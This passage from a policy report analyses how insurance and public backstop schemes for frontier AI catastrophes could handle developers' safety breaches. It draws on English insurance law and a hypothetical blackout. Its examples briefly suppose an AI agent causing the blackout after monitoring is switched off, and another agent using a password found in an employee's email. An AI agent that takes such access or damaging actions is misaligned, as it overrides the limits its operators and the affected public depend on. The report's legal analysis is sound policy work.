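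Opponents can object that disputes about causation would delay payment for years. CSIS cites the drug company Merck's claim for about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. Merck and its insurers fought over an exclusion for acts of war and settled only in January 2024. Under English law, the Insurance Act 2015 requires insurers to pay within a reasonable time, but an insurer with reasonable grounds for disputing a claim may withhold payment while the dispute continues. Supporters of a causal-link rule can reply that strict forfeiture would not have prevented Merck's dispute, which was about what an exclusion meant, and that a public scheme could pay claims first and resolve disputes afterwards.

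The rule is harder to defend when a breach did contribute to the loss. If the developer had switched off monitoring that would have stopped the agent, any causal-link rule would let the insurer refuse the $15 billion claim. But the hospitals and households had no more control over the monitoring than over the biological test, so the causal link is a good reason to punish the developer but not to leave its victims unpaid.

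### Paying victims and punishing the developer separately

Trout's 2024 proposal for a compulsory public indemnity comes closest to paying victims regardless of what the developer has done. But Trout does not discuss breaches of safety conditions, so part of this position also had to be constructed for this report.

British motor insurance offers a model. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, an insurer generally has to compensate a person its policyholder injures, even if the car was not in the good condition the policy required. The insurer can then recover the money from the policyholder.

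A similar rule would give the blackout victims their full $20 billion, even if the developer had switched off its monitoring. The state would recover nothing, because the developer would already have paid its $5 billion to the victims. Recovery would work better after a smaller disaster. If the blackout had cost $10 billion, the policy would have covered all of it, and the state and the insurer could have pursued the developer for the $5 billion it still had.

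After victims are paid, the state and the insurer would need a rule on which breaches let them recover the money from the developer. Requiring that the breach contributed to the loss is much less risky here than in a dispute over whether to pay victims, because if a court gets causation wrong, the cost falls on the state, the insurer or the developer's shareholders rather than the victims.

The main objection is that a developer with few assets would have little to fear from a breach. The penalty therefore has to come before the catastrophe. Weil wants the law to require developers to carry liability insurance and courts to award punitive damages after near misses. Under that proposal, if the agent had damaged a single substation in January, a court could have made the developer pay for the larger disaster it had risked. Trout doubts this would work. He argues that it has no legal precedent,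 that courts would estimate the risks inconsistently, and that developers might spend on lawyers instead of safety. He prefers his risk-based fee. A regulator could also fine the developer for each day the test was overdue, which would require no estimate of the catastrophe.

Taxpayers may object that they would pay for a careless company's victims. One answer, which Weil supports, is to make every frontier developer pay a share after a catastrophe, as reactor owners do. If ten other developers each paid up to $1 billion, the state could recover up to $10 billion of its $14.5 billion. This would be hard on careful companies, but it would give them a reason to pressure careless ones.

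Paying victims regardless of any safety breach is the most persuasive approach for liability insurance, because their compensation then does not depend on promises between other parties. But it works only if someone imposes penalties for the breach.

### Lies and deliberate breaches

The law is much stricter when a policyholder lies to obtain cover. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must disclose the important facts about the risk that its senior managers or the people who arrange its insurance know or ought to know. If it deliberately or recklessly fails to do so, and the insurer would otherwise have refused cover or offered different terms, the insurer can cancel the policy from the beginning and keep the premium. It can then refuse every claim, even for losses unrelated to the undisclosed facts.

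The outcome can therefore depend on when the lapse occurred. If the biological test fell overdue after the policy began, section 11 protects the developer's claim for the blackout. If the test was already overdue and managers knowingly told the insurer it was up to date, the insurer can rely on the stricter rule. This is defensible because the lie deprived the insurer of the chance to charge more or refuse the risk.

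But victims should not lose their compensation because the developer lied. Since November 2019, a British motor insurer has been unable to avoid paying an injured person by proving after the accident that the driver lied to get the policy. An AI scheme could work similarly. The insurer and the state could cancel cover for future harm, but they would still pay for earlier harm and recover what they can from the developer. The scheme should also protect an insurer that innocently repeated the lie to the state, since the insurer could otherwise owe $15 billion with no reinsurance. If several developers share a policy, one developer's fraud should affect only its own cover. The 2015 Act does this for fraudulent claims under group policies.

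English courts are more forgiving of some lies told after a loss. In *Versloot Dredging v HDI Gerling* (2016), water had flooded a cargo ship's engine room, and the owners' manager gave the insurers a false account of how the crew had responded to an alarm. The UK Supreme Court held by four votes to one that the lie did not defeat the claim, because the claim was valid whether or not the account was true. On this reasoning, a developer that lied after the blackout could still recover if the lie was irrelevant to its claim, but not if it forged its monitoring logs to hide a breach that would have defeated the claim.

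False safety reports during the policy are a separate problem. If the developer falsely reports that it has completed a biological test, the lie does not contribute to a blackout, but it prevents the state from acting on the missing test and makes the company's other reports harder to trust. California already forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Illinois also requires them to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and to send summaries to officers and directors every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If an employee had reported the missing test this way, senior managers could hardly claim later that they had not known.

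Section 11 makes no exception for deliberate breaches, so a developer that skipped the biological test to save money, but did not lie about it, would still be covered for the blackout. Deliberate breaches are easier to deter than accidental ones, which is an argument for denying cover, but a fine can deter them without endangering victims' compensation. If skipping the test saves $10 million and inspectors catch one skipped test in four, any fine above $40 million makes skipping it unprofitable.

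### Incident reporting and other broad duties

Some safety duties, such as incident reporting, reduce many risks at once. According to CSIS, Illinois developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The EU code asks its signatories to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. Such reports help governments and other companies prevent many kinds of loss, so an insurer could argue that a failure to report had some bearing on almost any catastrophe.

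Suppose the developer failed to report two incidents in January. In one, a chatbot gave a user partial instructions for growing a pathogen. In the other, an agent at a water company used a password it had found in an employee's email. A report about the password might have led the power utility to restrict its own agent, but a report about the pathogen would not. On the whole-term reading, either omission could defeat the claim for the blackout. A fairer rule would consider only what someone could have done in time with the missing report.

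Even then, it would be hard to prove that a missing report contributed to the loss. The insurer would have to show that officials would have read the report and warned the utility, and that the utility would have acted. A fixed penalty for each day of delay seems more suitable. English law already has a milder category of term, the mere condition. Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* explains that if a term is a mere condition rather than a condition precedent, the insurer cannot refuse the claim over a breach. It can only claim damages, which are usually small because the breach rarely costs it much. A term's label in the policy does not settle which kind it is. A statute could make incident reporting a mere condition and set a daily penalty in place of damages.

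### Drafting the scheme

The scheme's drafters could prevent many of these disputes. They should write a separate condition for each danger and state which losses it is meant to prevent. They should also define a breach as the particular thing the developer failed to do, so that a court could not follow *MOK* and consider the whole clause instead.

A few terms should apply whatever caused the loss, because the state has to specify which companies, models, countries and uses it covers. The statute should list these terms and provide that nothing else defines the cover. This would prevent an insurer from describing its customer as "a developer that follows its safety framework" and so turning every safety condition into a limit on the cover. Even the listed limits could leave victims unpaid, so developers should have to obtain cover for each frontier model before they release it.

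The policy and the reinsurance should share one test and one burden of proof. For example, the statute could require the insurer and the state to pay victims despite any breach, and let the insurer and the state recover from the developer only to the extent that they prove the breach contributed to the loss. In the original blackout case, they could probably recover nothing over the biological test or the late audit. If the developer had switched off its monitoring, they could pursue whatever assets it had left. The statute would also have to forbid the parties from contracting out of these rules. CSIS warns that, without a clear definition of an AI catastrophe, lawsuits could take up the first decade of a federal backstop. A vague rule on breaches could cause similar delays.

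Finally, the scheme needs penalties that do not depend on a loss. Trout and colleagues suggest splitting each audit into two rounds, with time between them to fix problems. A company that fixes them keeps its certificate and terms, but one that does not may pay a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal. Weil likewise expects insurers to make continued cover depend on safety fixes. A higher premium does not harm victims, but refusing to renew could leave the next victims without compensation unless the developer also has to stop running its models.

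In the blackout case, the state could have charged the developer a daily penalty as soon as the biological test was overdue and, after a month, barred it from releasing new models. By March 14, the developer would have paid two months of penalties, and the state would not need to raise the overdue test when the blackout victims claimed.
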